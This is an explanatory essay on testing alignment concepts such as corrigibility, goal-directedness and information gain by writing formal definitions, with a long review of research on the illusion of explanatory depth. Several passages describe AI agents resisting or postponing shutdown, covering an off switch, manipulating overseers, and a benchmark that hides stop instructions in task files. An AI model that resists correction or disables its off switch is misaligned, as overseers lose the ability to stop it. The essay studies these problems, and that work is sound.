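# Writing formal definitions as a test of informal alignment concepts

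## Informal concepts, formal definitions and the feeling of understanding

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of its theory rests on ideas that researchers first put into ordinary prose and only later, if at all, into mathematics. These ideas start as informal concepts, which people use to judge cases without having an exact definition. Formalization replaces an informal concept with a definition in mathematics or code that settles, for each case in its scope, whether or how far the concept applies. Some alignment researchers also use formalization to test whether they understood the informal concept.

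The idea of an AI that lets people switch it off leaves several questions open, even though most readers will feel that they know what it means. For example, an AI agent might be halfway through repairing a program when it receives a message telling it to stop. Does it matter who sent the message? If the agent replies that it will stop once it has saved its work, has it let people switch it off? If it foresees trouble and talks its operators into pressing the switch, is that a fault or a virtue?

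Anyone who builds a test has to answer questions like these. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts stop requests into recordings of AI agents at work and checks what the agent under test does next. The agents can check a digital signature, so only a request from the trusted operator counts. Postponing is scored as non-compliance. In separate runs, the stop requests are hidden in files that the agent reads during its task, and an agent that stops fails. These choices are reasonable, but none of them follows from the sentence about switching off. Some agents agreed to stop, gave no sign of wanting a delay, and still picked the action for postponing. The scoring rules classify them as non-compliant, but a reader with only the prose idea could argue it either way.

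### What a formal definition has to settle

A writer who explains a concept in prose relies on readers to fill in the ordinary cases, and nobody has to decide the odd ones until they come up. A formal definition has to cover the odd cases from the start, using only what its author wrote down.

Logicians add two rules, which *Definition II*, an article on the rules of definition, credits to the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski. First, it should be possible to rewrite any statement containing the new term in the older vocabulary. Second, the definition should not let anyone prove a statement in the older vocabulary that they could not prove without it. Adding a definition of "goal-directed" would break the second rule if it let someone derive that a certain chess program will resist shutdown. That conclusion does not contain the word "goal-directed", so the supposed definition would really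 be an assumption about chess programs.

A definition can obey both rules and still be poor, because people define things for different purposes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions, a boundary commission may want precision, a chemist wants accuracy, and a mathematician wants a definition from which a lot follows.

Two definitions of the same word may or may not define the same thing. "A whole number is even if 2 divides it" and "a whole number is even if its last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8" are worded differently but agree about every whole number, so they are equivalent. Defining a "sibling" as someone who shares both of your parents is inequivalent to defining it as someone who shares at least one, meaning that the two definitions classify at least one case differently. A half-sister satisfies only the second definition. She is a separating example, and one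 such example is enough to prove two definitions inequivalent. Equivalence is harder to establish, because definitions that agree on every case checked so far may still disagree on another. A family without half-siblings, for example, could use both definitions of "sibling" for generations without noticing a difference.

Two statements of what a shutdown-friendly agent should do can both pass for paraphrases of "lets people switch it off" and still disagree about whether the agent may talk its operators into pressing the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) compares several such statements. Elliott Thornley's 2024 version requires that the agent neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. Thorstad drops the ban on causing it, reasoning that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. An agent that warns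 its operators and urges them to press the button therefore fails Thornley's requirement but can pass Thorstad's.

### A small formal vocabulary

Many formal definitions in this area use the same few components. The most common setting is the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decision-making. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is) and rewards (numbers attached to the steps). "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

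A cleaning robot with an off switch makes a tiny example. Each step lasts one minute.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Clean | Running (probability 0.9) or off (0.1) | 1 |
| Running | Cover the switch | Covered | 0 |
| Covered | Clean | Covered | 1 |
| Off | None has any effect | Off | 0 |

A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation, possibly with probabilities. "Always clean" is one policy here. "Cover the switch, then clean" is another. A utility function gives each outcome or history a number for how good it is, and adding up the rewards along a history is one way to get that number. If the robot cleans for three minutes and then somebody switches it off, the history scores 3. (Many models also shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, the discount rate, so that sooner counts for more.)

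Over ten minutes, "always clean" earns about 6.5 on average, since the chance that the robot is still running falls by a tenth each minute. Covering the switch uses up the first minute but then earns 9. Over five minutes, leaving the switch alone earns slightly more than covering it, 4.1 against 4. The table includes nothing about survival or disobedience, but the policy that disables the switch scores higher when the job is long enough.

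The table also shows what a choice of vocabulary leaves out. The 0.1 covers both the robot's owner and a passing toddler, so we can't ask in this model whose use of the switch should count. To ask that, we would have to split the state "off" or add something to the states, and noticing this already teaches us a little about the informal idea.

Research models are often larger versions of the same thing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) place a language model in a grid with walls. The states are the squares and the actions are the four directions. The researchers compare the model's policy with an optimal one, which reaches the goal square by a shortest path.

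*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the same vocabulary to formalize a whole argument. People had long debated in prose whether highly intelligent agents tend to seek power, and the paper translates that claim almost word by word. It replaces "highly intelligent agents" with optimal policies, "tend to" with "for most reward functions", and "power" with the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It represents shutdown as a terminal state, one that no action leads out of, like "off" in the table.

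Turner and colleagues had trouble defining power. An obvious measure is the best total reward an agent can expect from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. But this includes the reward of the starting state, which the agent doesn't control, and it tends to grow without limit as discounting weakens. Turner and colleagues corrected both faults. Their measure still depends on which goals go into the average, because that dependence is part of the idea of power. If the only goal considered is to be in the terminal state, the terminal state counts as the most powerful. Their theorem therefore applies to most ways of assigning reward, in environments with certain symmetries. People had been able to argue informally about power-seeking without specifying which goals they were considering.

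### Three concepts that alignment arguments rely on

Even the field's name can be examined this way. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that the main conceptions of alignment often differ on what one is trying to align. Researchers have made sustained attempts to define three narrower concepts.

Corrigibility is, informally, an AI system's willingness to accept correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) divides this into four parts. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Soares and colleagues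 expect trouble because, for almost any utility function, an agent can score higher if it keeps running. They write that they are "not yet sure what corrigible behavior entails".

Alignment arguments rely on corrigibility in two places. First, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a system that stays open to correction as a more modest target if developers cannot write down all of human morality. Second, when sceptics object that people could simply turn a dangerous system off, the usual reply is that this may be hard to arrange. Thorstad doubts that existing arguments support this reply without further assumptions, for instance about how much an agent would care about human preferences after people had emphatically asked it to stop. It is hard even to discuss this disagreement until both sides agree on what an agent would have to do to count as resisting.

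Goal-directedness is, informally, the degree to which a system's behaviour aims at a goal. Many accounts of AI risk start from a system that competently pursues something nobody intended, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call the property a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI. Yet Arghal and colleagues note that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate the difficulty with a mouse that wants cheese. Does the mouse want this piece, or would any piece do? If it could only eat the cheese later, would it still go for it? If it wants cheese together with olives, but not on its own, does it want cheese? They suggest that nobody asked such questions before because nothing depended on the answers. They conclude that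 no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. The questions fall well short of establishing this, but they are fair ones to ask anyone who proposes a definition.

Optimization is, informally, pushing the world, or a search, toward outcomes that rank high by some standard. Developers build today's AI systems by optimization, adjusting a network step by step so that it scores better. A central worry is that the finished system may itself optimize for something other than what its developers trained it on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, and it produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. The comparison is vivid, but it applies the word "optimization" to natural selection, to training a network and to what goes on inside a mind,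 and saying what the three have in common takes some work.

### Deconfusion

MIRI calls that work deconfusion. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), Nate Soares, writing with colleagues, describes it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is a ten-year-old who wonders how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. According to Soares, the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. A twenty-year-old who has learned the later mathematics avoids the confusion without being cleverer than they were, because people can pass deconfusion on to others.

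Soares then applies the standard to "optimization", an idea on which the whole case of the institute Soares heads rests. Soares writes that explaining the term when pressed would take care to avoid talking nonsense, and counts this as a sign of still being confused about it.

Adam Shimi later widened the term "deconfusion". MIRI's examples had come from fundamental theory, and many readers thought the term covered only that. Shimi uses it to mean dissolving any confusion by reducing an idea to better-understood ones, always with some application in mind. This includes practical work on present-day AI as much as theory, and one of Shimi's examples is a cooking class. The most complete result is a full mathematical formalization with just the right freedom left in it, but a list of examples is enough for some purposes. Shimi also stresses the word "accidentally" in MIRI's definition, because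 people seldom notice that they are confused. They may shift the meaning of a word from one point to the next and feel, at most, a vague unease.

In most technical work, a muddled idea leads to a visible failure. A programmer who misunderstands a function gets a crash, but someone with a muddled idea of optimization can keep writing about it without finding the mistake. In 2018, Soares conceded that, for the time being, one had to judge whether MIRI's results reduced confusion mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. Researchers now have far more AI agents to experiment on, and experiments can turn up cases that the designers might not have imagined, such as an agent that agrees to stop and selects "postpone". But researchers need a scoring rule before they can start an experiment on shutdown, and repeating the experiment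 won't settle whether postponing is a kind of refusal.

The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide, because people overestimate how well they can explain how something works until they try, a tendency called the illusion of explanatory depth. Researchers therefore want an exercise that quickly fails when a concept is muddled. The leading candidate is formalization, based on the claim that trying to formalize a concept shows whether one understood it.

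MIRI's own account of the history of science complicates the claim. Michael Faraday discovered a wide array of electromagnetic phenomena guided by intuitions that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell later put them into equations. If someone had asked Faraday to write those equations, he would presumably have failed, but it would be odd to conclude that he did not understand electromagnetism at all.

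## Why trying to explain something lowers confidence

Most people's intuitions rest on far less understanding than Faraday's did, and psychologists have a simple way to show them this. They ask people to rate how well they understand some everyday thing, have them explain it, and then ask for a second rating, which is usually lower. These experiments are the main evidence that trying to explain something corrects a false feeling of understanding.

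### Rate, explain, rate again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. They first taught participants to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, participants wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They then answered a question that nobody could get right without knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

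The philosopher Petri Ylikoski recounts the experiments in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009). After each of these stages, participants rated again how much they had known at the start, so a lower rating meant they had known less than they thought. Ylikoski reports that the ratings fell strongly at each stage and that many participants were shocked at their own ignorance.

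Rozenblit and Keil also tested other kinds of knowledge. People were fairly accurate about how well they knew facts (national capitals), procedures (how to cook pasta) and stories (the plots of films). If people overrated themselves at everything, they should have overrated their knowledge of capitals too, so Rozenblit and Keil concluded that explanations of how things work are a special case.

They suggested four reasons for this, which Ylikoski lists. First, people can work out much of how a device works while looking at it, and they mistake what they can see for something they remember. Second, they confuse levels of explanation. Someone who knows that brakes stop a car feels that they also know what the brake lines and pads do. Third, an explanation has no obvious end, so it is harder to test whether you can fully explain a zipper than whether you can name the capital of Peru. Fourth,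 people rarely explain anything in full, so they have few past failures to learn from.

Ordinary English makes it easier to confuse the levels. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want to know which button to press, so an answer about short-range radio waves wouldn't help. People asked to rate how well they understand the speaker may instead rate how well they can operate it.

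Candice Mills and Keil reported the illusion in children in 2004. Other researchers have since found it for natural phenomena, political policies, mental disorders and historical events. The illusion may also be growing, since *Overconfidence without Understanding*, an experiment with 102 university students, found that explanations from AI chatbots increase it.

In 2016, Johnson and colleagues asked some participants only to reflect on how well they could explain a device. According to Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, reflection lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding, but writing out the explanation lowered them more. Reflection also had a larger effect for complicated things, such as a vacuum cleaner, than for simple ones, such as Velcro, while writing worked about equally well for both. This is mildly encouraging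 for the use of written definitions as a test, since the alignment concepts being defined tend to look simple.

The consequences of the lower ratings are less clear. An influential 2013 study by Fernbach and colleagues found that people became more moderate in their politics after trying to explain how policies work. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio repeated its experiments with samples of 306, 405 and 343 but did not find the key effects. People who discover that they can't explain a policy, such as a carbon tax, may still feel just as strongly about it.

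### Explaining a zipper and doubting snow

In the standard experiment, people re-rate their understanding of only the things they explained. Their lower ratings are usually interpreted as a sign that they noticed gaps in their knowledge of those things while trying to explain them. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this by having participants explain a single item and then re-rate all six items they had rated at the start.

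The first experiment used six mechanical devices, including a zipper, a helicopter and a quartz watch. The second added a control group, whose members typed a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. All participants in the second experiment were also told at the start that "understanding" meant being able to give the full causal chain, in case people had been changing how they interpreted the scale between the two ratings. The third experiment used two devices, two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two economic topics (immigration and trade with China). The table gives the average ratings before and after.

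| Experiment | Participants | Item they explained | Items they did not explain | Control group, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 3.99 to 3.60 | 3.99 to 3.45 | None |
| 2 | 327 | 3.47 to 3.11 | 3.47 to 3.03 | 3.56 to 3.37 |
| 3 | 264 | 4.07 to 3.86 | 4.01 to 3.59 | 4.10 to 3.95 |

After trying to explain a zipper, people became less sure that they understood zippers, helicopters and, in the third experiment, snow. Their confidence fell at least as much for the items they had not explained as for the zipper.

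The control group is awkward for the older studies too. Its members went down by 0.19 points in the second experiment merely from rating everything twice, about half the drop among the people who explained something. In the third experiment the explained item fell by 0.21 points and the control group's ratings by 0.15, which leaves very little for the explanation to have done. (Each person explained only one item and the items differed a lot, so these averages are rough. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining one thing lowers confidence in other things *more*.)

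Meyers and colleagues doubt that participants lowered their ratings because they guessed the experimenters wanted lower numbers the second time. In the third experiment, people who explained a speedometer rated their understanding of speedometers higher than before, but still lowered their ratings of everything else. The same thing happened with snow. People trying to please the experimenter would more likely have lowered all their ratings.

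Wilson and Marsh independently got a similar result with 74 undergraduates and twelve household devices. Each student explained six devices, re-rating each one immediately, and then re-rated the six they had not explained. The average rating across all twelve fell from 4.12 to 3.40, and it fell further for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones. Wilson and Marsh suggest that the students overgeneralized from their failures, though the students also re-rated the unexplained devices last, after giving all six explanations. Every student explained some devices, so the experiment can't show how much the ratings would have fallen without any explaining.

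Explaining a device seems to do more than make people feel generally ignorant, though that effect alone would fit the results above. Wilson and Marsh had assistants count the causal links in each explanation, meaning statements that one part acts on another, and asked the students how complete they thought their explanations were. Students who gave fewer links, or thought their explanation less complete, lowered their rating of that device more. Neither measure predicted how much they lowered their ratings of the other devices, though 74 students is a small sample for that question.

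Ethan Meyers extended the 2023 experiments in a doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (2024), and found the same pattern. Meyers used ChatGPT to score the explanations. The more a person's claimed understanding exceeded what they had managed to explain, the further their rating fell, but this relationship held only for the item they explained. Meyers concludes that a failed explanation has two temporary effects. People recognize gaps in their knowledge of the thing they tried to explain, and they feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

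The thesis also complicates the earlier comparison between kinds of knowledge. Participants overrated their knowledge of familiar film plots, which Rozenblit and Keil had found people judged well, but they did not overrate their knowledge of common procedures. When Meyers included common procedures among the items in the newer design, the illusion disappeared. It seems to depend on which other items participants are asked about, which is a reason not to treat the size of the drop as a fixed fact about human minds.

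The specific effect may work in both directions, which would explain why confidence in the explained item falls no further than confidence in the rest. People who explain a speedometer badly would lose confidence in their understanding of it, while people who explain it well would regain some. Averaged over everyone, the two changes would partly cancel, leaving what looks like the general effect. The rise for speedometers and snow fits this explanation, although nobody has tested it directly.

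The difference matters to anyone who wants to use such attempts as a test. A researcher might rate their understanding of corrigibility, optimization and photosynthesis at 6 each, spend an afternoon failing to define corrigibility, and then rate them 4, 5 and 5. At most one point of the two-point drop for corrigibility can reflect newly discovered confusion about it, because the rating for photosynthesis also fell by a point, even though the researcher never thought about photosynthesis that afternoon.

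The general drop in confidence may still be justified. If people overrate most of what they know, lowering their confidence in everything makes them more accurate on average. But a researcher deciding what to work on next needs to know which concept is confused and where, and a general drop doesn't show that. Meyers and colleagues also suspect that the effect is short-lived, so a researcher who comes away with only a feeling of doubt may have lost it by the following week.

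Losing confidence after a failed attempt is therefore weak evidence about the concept. It's better to ask the researcher which step they couldn't complete. In the experiments, too, the quality of what people wrote distinguished the specific effect from the general one.

### Scientists and other experts

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, and they answered questions about household objects. Ylikoski argues that trained researchers probably don't do better in their own field.

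Ylikoski distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding, and defines understanding as the ability to infer correctly what would happen if things were different. The sense of understanding is a feeling that helps people judge when they can stop looking for more information. It can be wrong because it gives them no direct access to the ability.

Ylikoski then gives four reasons to expect the illusion in science. Scientists have the same minds as everyone else. Their institutions give surprisingly little attention to explanations. Journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods, but explanations go into the discussion section, where editors often let them stay vague. Scientists at the frontier also have no expert explanation to compare with their own, whereas Keil's participants were given one at the end of the experiment. And because scientific work is divided among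 specialists, scientists have to judge how well other people understand things using only reputation and similar signs.

Ylikoski presents these as hypotheses about scientists and did not test them. The third reason fits alignment theory especially well, because nobody can give a researcher the expert account of goal-directedness at the end of the session. The second fits less well, since alignment researchers argue about concepts constantly, though arguing in prose may not improve their calibration.

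In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Fisher and Keil found that expertise makes people more confident that they can explain many things, and that they are then surprised by their own attempts. Better-educated participants judged themselves accurately on subjects they had picked up without formal study, but overestimated how well they could explain topics related to their area of concentration. This may be the most relevant finding in the literature here, because a researcher who feels sure about corrigibility has usually studied it.

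In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) take Keil's earlier argument much further and argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. Their extended example is linear regression, the fitting of a straight line to data, which most scientists use and think they understand. They also describe how Isaac Newton, in the 1690s, had to say which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. He calculated the answer correctly, but his explanation in words of why it was right was mistaken and would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

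Their essay drew replies. Yu, Ariens and Vanhasbroeck (2026), in *Bounded Understanding Is Still Understanding*, object that it applies the word "illusion" to understanding that is merely limited in scope. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, similarly argues that because every explanation is incomplete, the word should be kept for cases such as scientists who are unaware of how limited their explanations are. This seems right, and it clarifies Faraday's case. Ylikoski counts successful intervention and prediction, alongside explanation, as ways of showing understanding. Faraday could intervene and predict successfully over a wide range of cases, and lacking the equations would amount to an illusion only if he had thought he had them. Likewise, a researcher who can reliably say which of ten agents resist shutdown understands something about corrigibility. The illusion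 would be to think that they already have a definition that covers an eleventh agent and only need to write it down.

### From mechanisms to definitions

The published studies ask people to explain how something works or comes about. There appears to be no study in which people rate their understanding of a concept, try to define it exactly, and then rate their understanding again. There also appears to be none on formal specifications, or on researchers defining the terms of their own field. Anyone who cites the illusion of explanatory depth in support of formalization is therefore arguing by analogy.

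The analogy holds in part, because most of the reasons Rozenblit and Keil gave for the illusion would also apply to definitions. "A corrigible agent doesn't resist correction" gives the same kind of top-level insight as "brakes stop the car", but leaves "resist" and "correction" undefined. A vivid example, such as a robot and its off switch, can have the same effect as a zipper in front of you, because every question seems to have an obvious answer while you are looking at it. Few people ever write an exact definition of anything, so they have little experience of trying and failing.

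But a concept differs from a zipper in two ways. A zipper has a mechanism, so a person who fails to explain it has missed something knowable. A person who fails to define corrigibility may have missed something too, or there may be no single thing to find. Participants can also compare their explanations with an expert's, whereas the expert on corrigibility is often the person trying to define it.

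It is also unclear whether knowing a concept is more like knowing a procedure or knowing how a mechanism works. Sorting cases into corrigible and not corrigible resembles a procedure, such as cooking pasta, and people judge their command of procedures well. Stating the rule behind the sorting is closer to explaining a mechanism. If the analogy holds, researchers should be about right on how well they can sort ordinary cases but overconfident about stating the rule. This would be easy to test. Half of a group of researchers could try to define a concept while the other half copied out a text, and both halves could rate their understanding of that concept and several others before and after.

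Even without such an experiment, trying to formalize a concept has an advantage over explaining it aloud to a colleague because it leaves a written record. Psychologists could distinguish the two effects of a failed explanation because participants had written their explanations down, so someone else could count the causal links. Heck values formal models and written predictions in psychology for a related reason. Turning a theory into equations exposes hidden assumptions and mistaken derivations, and researchers who have written down their hypotheses can no longer ignore an explanation's failure.

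Suppose someone proposes that a robot is corrigible if it turns off whenever anyone presses its switch. A cleaning robot that covers its switch meets this definition, because nobody can press the switch. Someone explaining the idea in conversation could add that the switch has to stay within reach, and might sincerely believe they had meant this all along. If the definition is written down, a reader who has never met the author can find this flaw, and the author has to change the text to fix it. This works however confident the author felt before or after trying to explain the idea.

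## The steps from a phrase to a formula, and the gap each one exposes

The definition "a robot is corrigible if it turns off whenever anyone presses its switch" is flawed because its author never decided whether the switch has to stay within reach. Formalizing a phrase forces a series of decisions like this. *Math That Clicks* (2020) has a good example to follow through all of them. Alex Turner, who co-wrote the power-seeking paper, wrote the post and credits its main point to Andrew Critch.

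In the post, someone stranded on a desert island has to formalize what it means to gain information about something, or the rescuers won't take them home. They think of estimating a coin's bias, where seeing more flips makes them more confident in the true hypothesis. So perhaps people gain information about a hypothesis when an observation raises its probability. That definition fits memorizing facts in a history class and learning a friend's address, but not a believer in Newtonian mechanics who finds out that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way the theory doesn't predict. The believer becomes less confident in the theory, so by this definition they have *lost* information about it.

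Turner gives no numbers, so the figures for Mercury below are new calculations. They assume that an astronomer's credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in Newtonian mechanics falls from 0.99 to 0.5.

### Types and variables

A type signature states what kind of object something is by specifying its inputs and outputs. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* describes a 2022 course that had new alignment researchers ask what data structure would represent a formalized concept and what inputs and outputs the concept could have. They also asked about its degrees of freedom, meaning what could change without affecting its properties.

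"Information" has several possible type signatures. One function takes the probability of a single event and gives its surprisal, log₂(1/p), so an event with a one-in-eight chance has a surprisal of 3 bits. Another takes a set of probabilities and gives their entropy, the average surprisal, which measures how uncertain someone is. With two possibilities, entropy runs from 0 bits for certainty to 1 bit for even odds. A third kind takes the states of belief before and after a change and gives a number for the change.

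"Gaining information about a hypothesis" needs something of the third kind, but English uses the word "information" for all of them. Surprisal would be a poor substitute, because a hundred coin flips have a surprisal of 100 bits but the astronomer learns nothing about Mercury from them.

People get types wrong even when they start from exact mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In about 35% of the faulty translations it counts, the writer had missed a subtlety in how Lean represents types or operators. (In Lean, for instance, 2 minus 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers.)

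Traditional models of rational action treat the environment as a function that takes the agent's action and returns a result. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to formalizing good reasoning, points out that the environment is not of type "function" when the agent is inside it. Someone writing in prose can discuss what would happen if the agent acted differently without noticing that this assumes such a function.

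The next step is to name the variables. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008) is about words with an unstated input. For example, a building is on the left side of the road only for someone travelling in a particular direction. A definition can take the direction as an input or fix it in advance ("left for northbound traffic"). Either works, but confusion starts when two people fix different directions and keep arguing about which side the building is on.

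The castaway's formula hides an input in just this way. Turner writes it roughly as

Info-gain(h, o) = P(h | o) − P(h),

the probability of hypothesis *h* given observation *o*, minus its probability beforehand. The left side lists a hypothesis and an observation, but the right side also depends on P, the beliefs of whoever is observing. Suppose the anomaly in Mercury's orbit had a 1% chance of appearing if Newtonian mechanics was right and a 99% chance if it was wrong. Then an astronomer at 0.99 drops to 0.5, a colleague at 0.5 drops to 0.01, and a third who was completely certain doesn't move at all. "How informative is the anomaly?" has no answer until somebody specifies for whom.

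### For every case, for some, or on average

Quantifiers specify how many cases a statement covers, and prose often leaves them out. Even experts can get them wrong. In *A Note About Negative Information*, Gureckis (2021) recounts answering a question on Twitter by saying that information gain can never be negative. Gureckis had studied models of this type for years, and the answer contradicted a table in one of Gureckis's own papers.

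The reply and the table used "information gain" differently. In information theory, it usually means an average over everything one might observe, which can't be negative. Cognitive scientists also use it for a single observation, where it can be negative because a surprising observation can leave a person less sure than before. Even the average is guaranteed not to be negative only if the person computes it with their own expectations. If those are badly wrong, the observations that actually arrive can make the person less certain on average.

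In an example from Commenges (2015), *Information Theory and Statistics*, an engine catches fire on one flight in a thousand, and a plane with an engine on fire has an even chance of crashing. A passenger who learns that an engine is on fire goes from being nearly certain of landing safely to being as uncertain as possible. Averaged over all flights, though, knowing the state of the engines makes passengers less uncertain.

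The order of the quantifiers also matters. Turner's post lists contractions, a kind of mathematical function, as a formal idea that matches its name, because they "bring points closer together". A commenter objected that this description is too weak, because a contraction needs a single factor below 1 that bounds the shrinkage for *every* pair of points. If one distance shrinks by a factor of 0.9, the next by 0.99, the next by 0.999, and so on, every pair gets closer, but no single factor below 1 covers them all, and the main theorem about contractions no longer holds.

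Mistakes of this sort are hard to notice because the result may look fine. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) examines software that translates mathematical prose into Lean, using as an example the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The software can omit the requirement that the set isn't empty, which human readers take for granted. It can also scramble the quantifiers and produce something trivial, such as the statement that for every point there is a point where the function is at least as large, which is true because the same point will do. Software can then prove the trivial statement without any error message, and for that reason the paper describes this as the most likely failure in practice. In its pilot study, 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis had drifted from the original meaning, even though mathematicians had already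 made those sentences far more precise than a phrase like "lets people switch it off".

### Three measures of one change of mind

"Gain" also implies a comparison, and the writer has to choose what to compare. For the astronomer there are at least three options: the change in credence in Newtonian mechanics, the change in entropy, or the divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones. Divergence is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each possibility's new probability to its old one.

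The entropy at a credence of 0.99 is 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01), or about 0.08 bits. At 0.5 it is exactly 1 bit.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in credence | 0.5 − 0.99 | −0.49 | How much more does the astronomer believe the theory? |
| Fall in entropy | 0.08 − 1 | −0.92 bits | How much less uncertain is the astronomer? |
| Divergence of new beliefs from old | 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) | +2.33 bits | How far did the astronomer's beliefs move? |

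All three results are correct. The astronomer believes the theory less, is more uncertain, and has changed their beliefs a lot. The question "how much did the astronomer learn?" could have meant any of these before anyone tried to write a formula.

The comparison also interacts with the quantifiers. Before looking at Mercury, the astronomer would have given the anomaly a chance of about 2%. If no anomaly appeared, their credence would rise from 0.99 to 0.9999. Weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes, the average fall in entropy and the average divergence are both about 0.06 bits, and Commenges shows that these two averages are always equal. The average change in credence is always exactly zero, because a person who expected the evidence to raise their credence should have raised it already. So under the castaway's definition, nobody could ever expect an experiment to provide information,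 which seems a worse fault than the minus sign in the case of Mercury.

### Trying cases and varying the formula

The castaway tested the definition on the coin, the history class and the address. In each case someone becomes more confident of something true, so none of them could reveal the problem. Turner warns that working only from intuition to mathematics can anchor people on partial answers and amplify confirmation bias. A better set of cases would include some where rival definitions are likely to give different answers.

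One such case is a complete reversal. Suppose a second, independent anomaly lowers the astronomer's confidence in Newtonian mechanics from 0.5 to 0.01. They are now as sure that it is wrong as they once were that it was right, so their entropy is back at 0.08 bits. The total fall in entropy is zero, which by that measure means they have learned nothing, whereas the divergence from their original beliefs is 6.50 bits.

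Even if the report about Mercury was a misprint, divergence still measures a change of 2.33 bits in the astronomer's beliefs, though many people would call that being misinformed. The phrase "gaining information" doesn't specify whether information has to be true, and none of the three measures has an input for the truth. Anyone who thinks truth should count has to add a variable for it.

Ordinary cases can also be too easy a test. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), Wentworth imagines engineers who want to be sure that a device leaks no secrets by radio. They define "no leak" as zero correlation between the radio signal and the signals inside, and an adversary then extracts the secrets with subtler statistics. For example, if the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the radio emits its square, the correlation is zero, yet whoever receives a 0 knows the internal signal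 exactly. Requiring zero mutual information, which is the average fall in entropy from the passenger example, rules this out. Wentworth is concerned with definitions that an AI system will optimize against, where it isn't enough that exceptions are rare. He proposes proving, and checking empirically, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

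Varying the formula can reveal faults without new cases. Some changes should make no difference. For example, using natural logarithms instead of base 2 only changes the unit. Negating the hypothesis should also make no difference, since learning whether Newtonian mechanics is right is the same as learning whether it is wrong. But when the astronomer's credence that it is right fell by 0.49, the credence that it is wrong rose by 0.49. The castaway's formula therefore implies that the same observation both added and removed information about the same question. Entropy and divergence have the same value under either phrasing.

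Other changes ought to affect entropy but don't. Entropy depends on the probabilities but not on which outcomes they belong to, so the complete reversal left it unchanged. Commenges gives a more practical example, with two forecasts of a storm's wind speed. In one, the speed is around 100 km/h, give or take 10. In the other, it is close to either 50 or 200, with equal chances. The first forecast has the higher entropy, because the second concentrates on two narrow ranges. Anyone deciding whether to evacuate would call the second far more uncertain. This counts against entropy only if the informal idea of uncertainty included how far apart the outcomes are, which most people will not have considered.

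### Turner's two checks

The castaway went from an intuition to a formula, but Turner also wants to be able to get back from the formula to the intuition. One can check this by replacing the suggestive names with gibberish and seeing whether someone who already knows the concept recognizes it in the formula. Turner thinks that P(h | o) − P(h), disguised in this way, brings to mind becoming more confident and nothing else. Readers would presumably recognize the fall in entropy as becoming less uncertain, and divergence as beliefs moving. If so, the check would at least supply more accurate names for all three.

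This check is soft because it relies on the reader's judgement. A reader who learned in a textbook that one of these formulas is called "information gain" will recognize it for that reason alone.

The other check is stricter. One writes down the desiderata, the properties that a good definition should have, and tries to prove that only one formula has them all. The classic example is Claude Shannon's derivation of entropy in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon wanted to measure how uncertain we are about an outcome when we know only the probabilities, and set three requirements:

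1. The measure is continuous, so tiny changes in the probabilities don't make it jump.
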